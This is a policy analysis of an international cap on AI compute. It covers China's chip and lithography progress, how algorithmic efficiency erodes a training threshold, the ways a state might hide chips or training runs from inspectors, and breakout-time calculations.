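Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. He also said the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get chips. The paperwork therefore seems tolerable, but the higher price of permitted chips would be a larger burden. If a permitted chip cost $15,600, a buyer who refused a $12,000 outside chip would give up a saving of $3,600 per chip. Supporters of a cap can reply that the extra money is worth paying to avoid a much greater danger, but only people who believe in the danger will be persuaded.

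The sovereignty objection is that one country should not decide how others use machines they own. The US remote-access rule applies to operators abroad even if they did not help import the chips, and China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures. A treaty would answer much of this objection, because each importing country would enforce its own law under terms it had helped negotiate. But a treaty would take longer to agree on and would depend on governments that might enforce it half-heartedly.

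Unequal access is probably the most serious of these threats to a cap's durability. Under the Diffusion rule, close allies faced no country limit, while every country in the middle group had the same basic allocation, whatever its population. The present rules have a similar effect within a single country. A US-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive advanced chips if the supplier reports the sale, but a Malaysian-owned one needs a licence. Countries that receive few permitted chips have the least to lose from buying outside ones, so an unfair cap would create customers for the suppliers it was meant to exclude.

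Members could offer poorer countries a guaranteed share of permitted chips, or cheap access to computing in monitored data centres. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries money and later deadlines. Rented computing would be easier to monitor than exported chips, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted computing nobody else could switch off.

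## Can a country outside the cap build its own chip supply?

A government that wants computing capacity nobody else can shut off has to make its own chips. China has tried harder than any other country since October 2022, when the United States restricted its access to AI chips and chipmaking tools. Four years later, its leading chip designer, Huawei, produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, in factories that still rely on foreign machines. Under a cap, that small output would matter more because permitted production would stop growing.

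### Four years of Chinese AI chips

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reached 7-nanometre production in 2022, four years after TSMC. But many of Huawei's early Ascend AI chips contained silicon from Taiwan. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei had placed orders through other companies, including Sophgo, a chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024.

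These stocks supported much of the production in 2025, when Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips by Epoch AI's estimate. McGuire had calculated that even this many chips, twice the top public estimate at the time, would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in total, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

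Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use slower, more ordinary memory, and most of the rest would use up the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17-fold in 2027. Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power with each generation. It has moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, and plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980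 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Nvidia is improving too, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Weaker software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but for running its models rather than training them.

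| Year | Assumption | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All memory sources, including stockpiles | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese memory | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Chinese memory capacity grows 18-fold from 2026 | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

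These percentages are low partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to quadruple by 2028. If a cap froze Nvidia's output at its 2026 level, Huawei's output in the 2030 scenario would be 52% to 78% of Nvidia's. Under that optimistic scenario, a country that would be far behind without a cap could become a major supplier within four years of a freeze. Even Huawei's 2026 output could fill eight clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

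### Advanced fabs without EUV machines

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a customer in China. SMIC instead uses the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints with light of a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, focus the light through a layer of water. One exposure can print features for 28-nanometre chips. To reach 7 nanometres, engineers use multipatterning, which splits a pattern into several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. TrendForce (2026) notes that multipatterning lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

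Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects are scattered at random, with D defects per square centimetre, the yield for dies of area A is about e^(−A × D). Huawei shrank each of its two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between the Ascend 910C and the 950, probably for this reason. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, this would raise yield from 26% to 45%. The smaller dies also help explain why the 950 has less rated processing power than the older 910C.

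SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. The number of wafers is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all this capacity went to Huawei's Ascend chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000, so the two sources differ by about a factor of two on SMIC's existing capacity.

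Memory currently limits Huawei more than logic dies do. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times what Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. After that, Huawei's weaker logic dies become the main limit.

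A country can make large numbers of AI chips long before it can make the best ones. To prevent this, the cap's members would have to deny outsiders memory, DUV machines and servicing for machines already sold, as well as EUV machines.

### Which parts are hardest to replace

China has made good progress with the machines that etch wafers and deposit materials on them, but much less with lithography. A state-owned company in Shanghai has started mass production of immersion DUV machines. It plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine since September 2025, but it has made its 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines that Chinese companies bought before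 the restrictions.

The EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML machines.

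Optics seem to be the main obstacle. EUV machines guide light with mirrors that take Zeiss months to make, and the people who described the project to Reuters said its researchers had struggled to obtain comparable ones. Zeiss's EUV subsidiary supplies only ASML, so a rival can't buy the mirrors from it.

The light source is hard to build because it has to run continuously. In ASML's design, lasers strike molten tin 50,000 times a second to create plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the light must be powerful and reliable and must not cause too much contamination. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype source that it said was 90% Chinese-made and would be ready for sale in three to five years. But *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype's performance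 is far below what commercial chipmaking requires.

China would have to replace a network of suppliers. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. One missing material can stop production, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that even the older DUV machines need. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* adds that toolmakers learn by running thousands of real wafers with an expert customer. ASML had TSMC, Intel and Samsung as customers, and all three invested in the company. Chinese chipmakers have less experience, and for years they avoided Chinese lithography machines because ASML's produced more working chips.

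### How long full independence could take

Many forecasts disagree because they refer to different milestones. The Chinese government wants the country's EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is for commercial production, which ASML's EUV technology reached in 2019, 18 years after the company had its first prototype.

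AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history. ASML shipped EUV demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. If China's 2025 prototype is at the same stage as those demonstration machines, equivalent production would begin between 2037 and 2039. A second calculation counts from the start of each industry's effort. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips 23 years after a US-led EUV consortium was founded in 1997. Adding 23 years to China's 2015 industrial plan gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when Huawei became heavily involved, gives 2044. Similar calculations put large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese DUV machines between 2032 and 2038.

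This method uses one company's experience, and China's could differ. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin. They can study stolen designs and dismantled machines, and they have far more state money and increasingly capable AI to help with design and simulation. But ASML started with suppliers that were already the best in the world. Better AI is the factor most likely to make China faster than a forecast based on the 2000s, though it can't replace all the physical testing.

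| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Expected date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the EUV project | First working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Engineers solve the optics problem soon |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines, and EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | 2030 | Not stated in the forecast cited by AI Futures Project |
| UBS | Immersion DUV machines in volume | 2028 to 2031 | China is about where ASML was in 2004, and patents show its progress |
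| UBS | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 | The same |
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre chips on Chinese DUV machines at large scale | Mid-2030s | China needs about as long as ASML and its customers did |
| AI Futures Project | 5-nanometre chips on Chinese EUV machines at large scale | Late 2030s | The same |
| If Anyone Builds It | A copy of the whole AI chip supply chain | More than a decade | Decades of investment are hard to repeat |

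UBS and AI Futures Project disagree less about DUV than their dates suggest, because a factory can build immersion DUV machines in volume years before chipmakers can use them for profitable 7-nanometre production. The last estimate, from If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, is for technologically advanced countries starting a new supply chain, but China has already done part of that work.

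Official targets have been too optimistic so far. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* mentions an earlier report that Huawei aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but that Ahn hadn't heard of anyone using it in mass production. Such announcements can attract funding or pressure Washington to relax its controls, so a large purchase by SMIC would be much better evidence of progress.

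### Did the controls speed up China's effort?

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, warned that the controls would force China to develop the technology itself, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) points out that Chinese chip production grew faster after the controls. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the controls caused the faster growth.

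The behaviour of Chinese buyers is stronger evidence. Before the controls applied to it in 2022, the Chinese memory maker YMTC had bought roughly half of its factory equipment from US suppliers. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Huawei began supporting Chinese toolmakers after an earlier US restriction cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Both companies had commercial reasons to keep buying the better foreign products until they lost access to them.

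Defenders of the controls reply that China had been seeking independence for two decades. The government backed a new lithography company, SMEE, in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008, and made EUV a national goal in 2015. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) argues that even without the controls, Chinese firms would have taken the market for simpler tools, helped by subsidies and pressure to buy Chinese products. It cites solar panels and batteries, where Chinese companies displaced foreign competitors without being cut off from foreign technology. Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

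Both sides can be right, because they are partly measuring different things. The controls appear to have increased the share of China's tools and chips that are made in China, while reducing its total computing power. The state had wanted domestic lithography machines since 2002, but SMEE sold hardly any of its more advanced ones while chipmakers could buy from ASML. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers, which state funding had failed to do. They also denied SMIC machines it could have used to make more and better chips in the meantime.

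Comparing tools that the United States restricted with tools it did not could separate these effects better. If Chinese brands gained as much market share in unrestricted tools as in restricted ones, the controls probably contributed little to the substitution. If they gained mainly in restricted tools, the critics would have a stronger case.

China's effort to build its own chip supply no longer seems to depend on the controls, whatever started it. After refusing Nvidia's H20, a move McGuire thought in late 2025 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, Beijing also kept out most of the better H200s to help its own chipmakers. A new cap would therefore give China little additional reason to build its own supply. It might have a larger effect on countries that now feel safe relying on Nvidia.

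### Open, secret and small producers

A great power that builds its chip supply openly can subsidize the work, draw on a large home market and give orders to its own companies. Chinese firms will spend about $44 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2026 and $61 billion in 2028, according to a Goldman Sachs forecast cited by TrendForce. Other governments can see most of this effort and can delay it by withholding tools and parts, but they can't inspect the factories or order them to close.

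A country that signed a cap and then cheated would have to hide its chipmaking, and a large fab is very difficult to hide. Patel and colleagues traced Huawei's network of factories through satellite images, company ownership and equipment purchases. They estimate that the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also identified an overhead bridge that could carry wafers between a SMIC building under US restrictions and a neighbouring one that could legally import tools.

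A fab's purpose and yield are easier to hide than its building. A satellite image can show the bridge between SMIC's two buildings, but not which wafers cross it. A government could declare a plant for phone or car chips and make AI chips there, as long as it kept inspectors away from the production line. CSIS expects China to conceal its capacity and yields, and thinks the United States might discover a major advance one or two years late. Even a two-year delay would leave at least a year to respond to a new fab that takes three to five years to reach full production, but it would leave no time to respond to undeclared production in an existing fab.

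The TSMC case suggests that cheating in an existing fab is the greater danger. TSMC's factories, the most important chip factories in the world, made nearly three million dies for Huawei even though the company had legal reasons to refuse the orders. Besides counting the wafers a fab processed, inspectors would need to know who ordered each batch and where the chips went.

Research is easier to hide than production. Workers at the Shenzhen laboratory used false names, and Huawei kept teams from learning about each other's work. Reuters revealed the prototype several months after it was completed, although intelligence services may have known earlier. Even so, the project left traces, including recruitment of ASML staff, purchases of second-hand parts, and patents on light sources.

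*If Anyone Builds It* argues that watching a few key suppliers should be enough to prevent a secret supply chain. That is plausible today because a new leading fab needs ASML's machines. Watching suppliers would become less reliable if China could make all the important tools itself, since a secret Chinese fab would then need few foreign deliveries.

A country would also need somewhere to run its secret chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and other information that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. CSIS warns that an aluminium smelter or other large power user could provide cover for such a site. Inspectors might then find the building without recognising that it held AI chips.

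A smaller state is much less likely than China to build a complete supply chain, because it would lack China's home market and engineering workforce. It would also probably have to buy its machines from the same few companies that a cap would control. It could more easily buy chips from a great power outside the cap. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, although Chinese demand exceeds what the company can make.

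A small country that already has an essential part of the supply chain matters much more to a cap than its population or military power would suggest. If the Netherlands stayed outside a cap and let ASML sell freely, other countries outside it could buy lithography machines instead of developing their own, which is the hardest step in building an independent chip supply.

### What if the United States slowed down alone?

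A cap that applied only to US developers could also help China, even if China made no more chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts China's best models about six to seven months behind those of the United States. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. They benefit from published research, cheaper versions of training data that American companies bought first, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

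The larger estimate starts from hardware. IFP calculates that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that gap through distillation, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from a few cases, such as DeepSeek's experiments. ChinaTalk thinks the true US lead may be about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies wait longer to release their best models.

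Chinese developers depend on US models, which limits how much China would gain from a short American slowdown. If US companies released models six months later, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to preserve the US lead or even increase it. Limits on US compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

The 16-fold advantage amounts to four doublings. If each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. On this rough estimate, halving US compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by about six and a half, nearly all of the present gap. The actual loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers gain less from following the leader as they get closer to it.

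A lasting freeze would threaten the US lead more than a single cut. If US compute stayed fixed while China's doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years. China's own factories may not support such growth before 2028 because of the memory shortage, but imported or rented chips could fill some of the gap. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, attributes the compute shortage at Chinese developers to limited capital as well as export controls. More chips would therefore help them only if they could afford to buy and run them.

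After a complete US halt, Chinese developers would have no new US models to follow, but they could keep learning from existing ones until they caught up. MIRI estimates that this would take about six months, and ChinaTalk's figures are consistent with that. But those figures measure the gap between the two countries, not how fast China would advance once nobody was ahead of it, so they support a US-only slowdown lasting months much better than one lasting years.

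American companies are also making their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers have collected 90% to 99% less data since the company hid its models' full reasoning and took other measures. These defences don't hide the code a model writes or the actions it takes, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences worked, the United States could slow down for longer before China caught up. But China would then have to do more of its own research, so under a later cap, policymakers could no longer count on Chinese developers slowing down when American ones did.

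## How quickly do better algorithms wear down a fixed cap?

Even if no country outside a cap ever built an AI chip, a fixed training threshold would weaken, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A developer who obeys the threshold perfectly can therefore build a better model under it each year. The effect of this algorithmic progress compounds:

effective compute after t years = C × gᵗ

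C is the cap, and g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. Effective compute is the compute developers would have needed to get the same result with the methods they had when the cap began. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two.

Barnett cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The time until the same capped computing capacity can do ten times as much is ln 10 / ln g.

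| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time until the cap is worth 10 times as much | Time until it is worth 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 20 months |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of that. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer who stayed under the ceiling could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after about 4.2 years. If they improved 60-fold a year, it would take a little over a year. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list have ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP, so they would have allowed most of those Claude models from the start.

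### Why the estimates differ

Estimates near the low end usually come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Researchers gather data on many models from different years and fit a formula such as:

L = E + (A / Nᵅ) × e^(−at) + (B / Dᵝ) × e^(−bt)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since the first models in the sample. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The terms with t allow for a newer model doing better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data. After fitting the constants, researchers can calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach a given loss.

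This method leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and let models reason at length before they answer. Both can greatly improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, so estimates based on capability tend to be higher.

The 60-fold figure, which Barnett takes from Scher, measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a latecomer can train on the leader's answers. The 60-fold figure is therefore probably a better guide to how soon a violator could copy a known dangerous system, while the lower figures are better for judging how soon someone could build a new kind of system under a cap.

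A small model can also perform impressively for its size without any saving in training compute. Developers often train small models on more data than would be most efficient, because the finished model is then cheaper to run.

### What the 2026 loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

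The improvement was uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

OpenAI published the losses without the compute behind them, so they don't show whether g also rose sevenfold. A lower loss can come from a larger training run as well as from better methods. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The LessWrong forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the sudden drop was a one-time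 catch-up.

The measurements are also uncertain. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and that the published losses may not correct for this. The test set is small, but the drop in 2026 is large, and thezvi doubts it is an artefact.

Loss also did not reflect most of the progress before 2026. The table shows Kaplan's comparison of loss with a capability index that combines many test results.

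| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Estimates of g from pretraining alone would therefore have left out most of what OpenAI's developers learned between GPT-4o and o3.

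### Does research need large amounts of compute?

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so a cap that made compute scarce should also reduce g. Pachocki writes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Companies also behave as if experiments were valuable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If OpenAI had continued its usual pattern of growth, it would have trained GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP on at least 200,000 of those chips. Instead, it used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, probably in part because it needed the chips for customers and experiments. But researchers had also found ways to improve models with less compute, so a shortage may push them to look for more efficient methods.

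Suppose a share s of progress depends on large experiments, and the cap prevents all of them. The yearly gain then falls from g to g^(1−s). One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan put the share at about 90%. If g were 3, that share would reduce the gain to about 1.12, and better algorithms would take 21 years to weaken the cap by a factor of ten. With a share of 50%, they would take 4.2 years. A training threshold would prevent far fewer experiments than assumed here, because researchers could run any number of small ones below it. A production quota would prevent more, but only after several years.

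The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much people can learn from small experiments. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR puts the total gain at 33-fold, which is between five- and sixfold a year. MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, twice as many as the contest uses.

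These gains may not carry over to leading models. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and METR (2026) warns that training it probably differs greatly from training a model with more than 100 billion. The published record also omits the ideas that failed.

AI systems could take over some of this research. METR had six models work on an already highly optimised version of the speedrun, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

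METR found a much larger effect when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, g would rise from 3 to 9, and a cap would weaken by a factor of ten in about one year instead of two.

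However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether AI researchers run short of compute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

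Even if METR is right, Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period, so its research might have gone more slowly under a cap. On this evidence, a training threshold alone would probably slow algorithmic progress very little. A deep cut in hardware would slow it more, but how much more is unknown.

### Small sites, longer answers and home computers

A developer could avoid inspection by training one model across many small sites. In a common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others only the changes, so the sites need much less bandwidth. Under MIRI's rules, a site with 16 H100s needs no monitoring. Sixty-four such sites would have 1,024 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 days at full speed. If slow connections cut the speed to a tenth, the same computation would take about 16 weeks. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained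 a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, because large models need a lot of it. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett warns that a competent violator might disguise it.

Developers can also get around a training threshold by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers increased the computing used for answers. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the two effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests that some of the recent gains depend on more attempts or outside tools. Barnett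 notes that dangerous amounts of computing for answers might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

Compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single gaming card could train a dangerous model. A card with a tenth of an H100's speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of continuous use. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP today, algorithms that improved threefold a year would bring it within reach of that card in about nine and a half years, and algorithms that improved 60-fold a year would do so in about two and a half. The card's limited memory would probably delay this, but faster cards would make it happen sooner.

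### Lowering the threshold every year

Regulators could offset algorithmic progress by dividing the threshold by g each year. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency improves threefold a year (g = 3). The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach the threshold in 100 days at full speed.

| Years after the start | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed | What inspectors would have to find |
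|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 11,600 | A building with large cooling towers or chillers |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | A building with less distinctive cooling |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | A building with cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 | A smaller building with ordinary cooling |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 | One or two 12-metre containers |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 48 | Six servers |
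| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 16 | Two servers |

On this schedule, within about two months a violator's cluster could be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. By the sixth year, the cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's 16-chip rule. Reaching that point would take 19 months with 60-fold progress a year, and 16 years with 1.5-fold progress a year.

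Chips run below full speed in real training, so a violator might need two or three times as many. But a violator who could wait a year instead of 100 days would need less than a third as many.

The shrinking size matters much less for chips that inspectors already monitor, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect supervision to cost more at a lower threshold. So a thorough initial count of chips would probably help more than better satellites.

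A violator could also start with an existing model instead of training one from scratch. MIRI's draft sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for this further training, and regulators would have to lower that too. They would also need to know g, but they couldn't measure improvements that a developer kept secret. METR (2026) adds that capability gains are a lagging measure, because they become visible only once a model has them.

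Pachocki proposes a limit that better methods would not loosen. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies can compare losses if they share test data, as Microsoft showed when it measured its MAI-2 model's loss at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but objects to relying on loss as a limit. Developers could game the measure or do more reinforcement learning, which improves a model without changing its loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. None of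 these measures would catch a secret project, so governments would still need to find hidden chips.

### Restricting research

Barnett expects governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of secret laboratories too. Rival governments might still notice if leading researchers disappeared from public work, because there are relatively few such researchers.

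The speedrun shows how hard it would be to go further, since people with eight chips and some spare time produced those improvements. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was using existing models for research.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow progress, but even an imperfect ban could help. If it halved the pace of progress, lowering g from 3 to about 1.7, the schedule would take 12 years instead of six to reach two servers.

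### Setting the cap by breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules allow to a dangerous capability. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, governments would first decide how much warning they needed, then set limits on models, chips and research to provide it. A target of two or three years would leave some margin, because a breakout time estimated at three years could easily turn out to be one year.

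A simple model shows which limits matter most. Suppose a dangerous system takes D FLOP with today's methods, and a violator's hidden chips perform H FLOP a year. If efficiency keeps improving, the breakout time T satisfies:

H × (gᵀ − 1) / ln g = D

In this invented example, D is 10²⁸ FLOP. The violator has 10,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so H is about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

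| Assumptions | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hidden H100s, threefold yearly progress | 3.3 years |
| 5,000 hidden H100s, threefold yearly progress | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 hidden H100s, progress at half that pace | 5.3 years |
| 10,000 hidden H100s, 60-fold yearly progress | 1.2 years |

Finding half of the hidden chips adds about seven months to the time a violator needs, while halving the pace of algorithmic progress adds two years. A violator who waited two years while methods improved threefold a year would then need only 1.4 years, down from 3.3. To restore the original time, inspectors would have to find eight of every nine hidden chips.

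Governments could also order companies to delete their strongest models, so that a violator would have to start from a weaker one. But a violator could still start from the best model that anyone can download, and inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone.

D is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict which capabilities would appear at which loss. Barnett expects that governments may recognise a danger point only after developers have passed it, and therefore recommends acting early.

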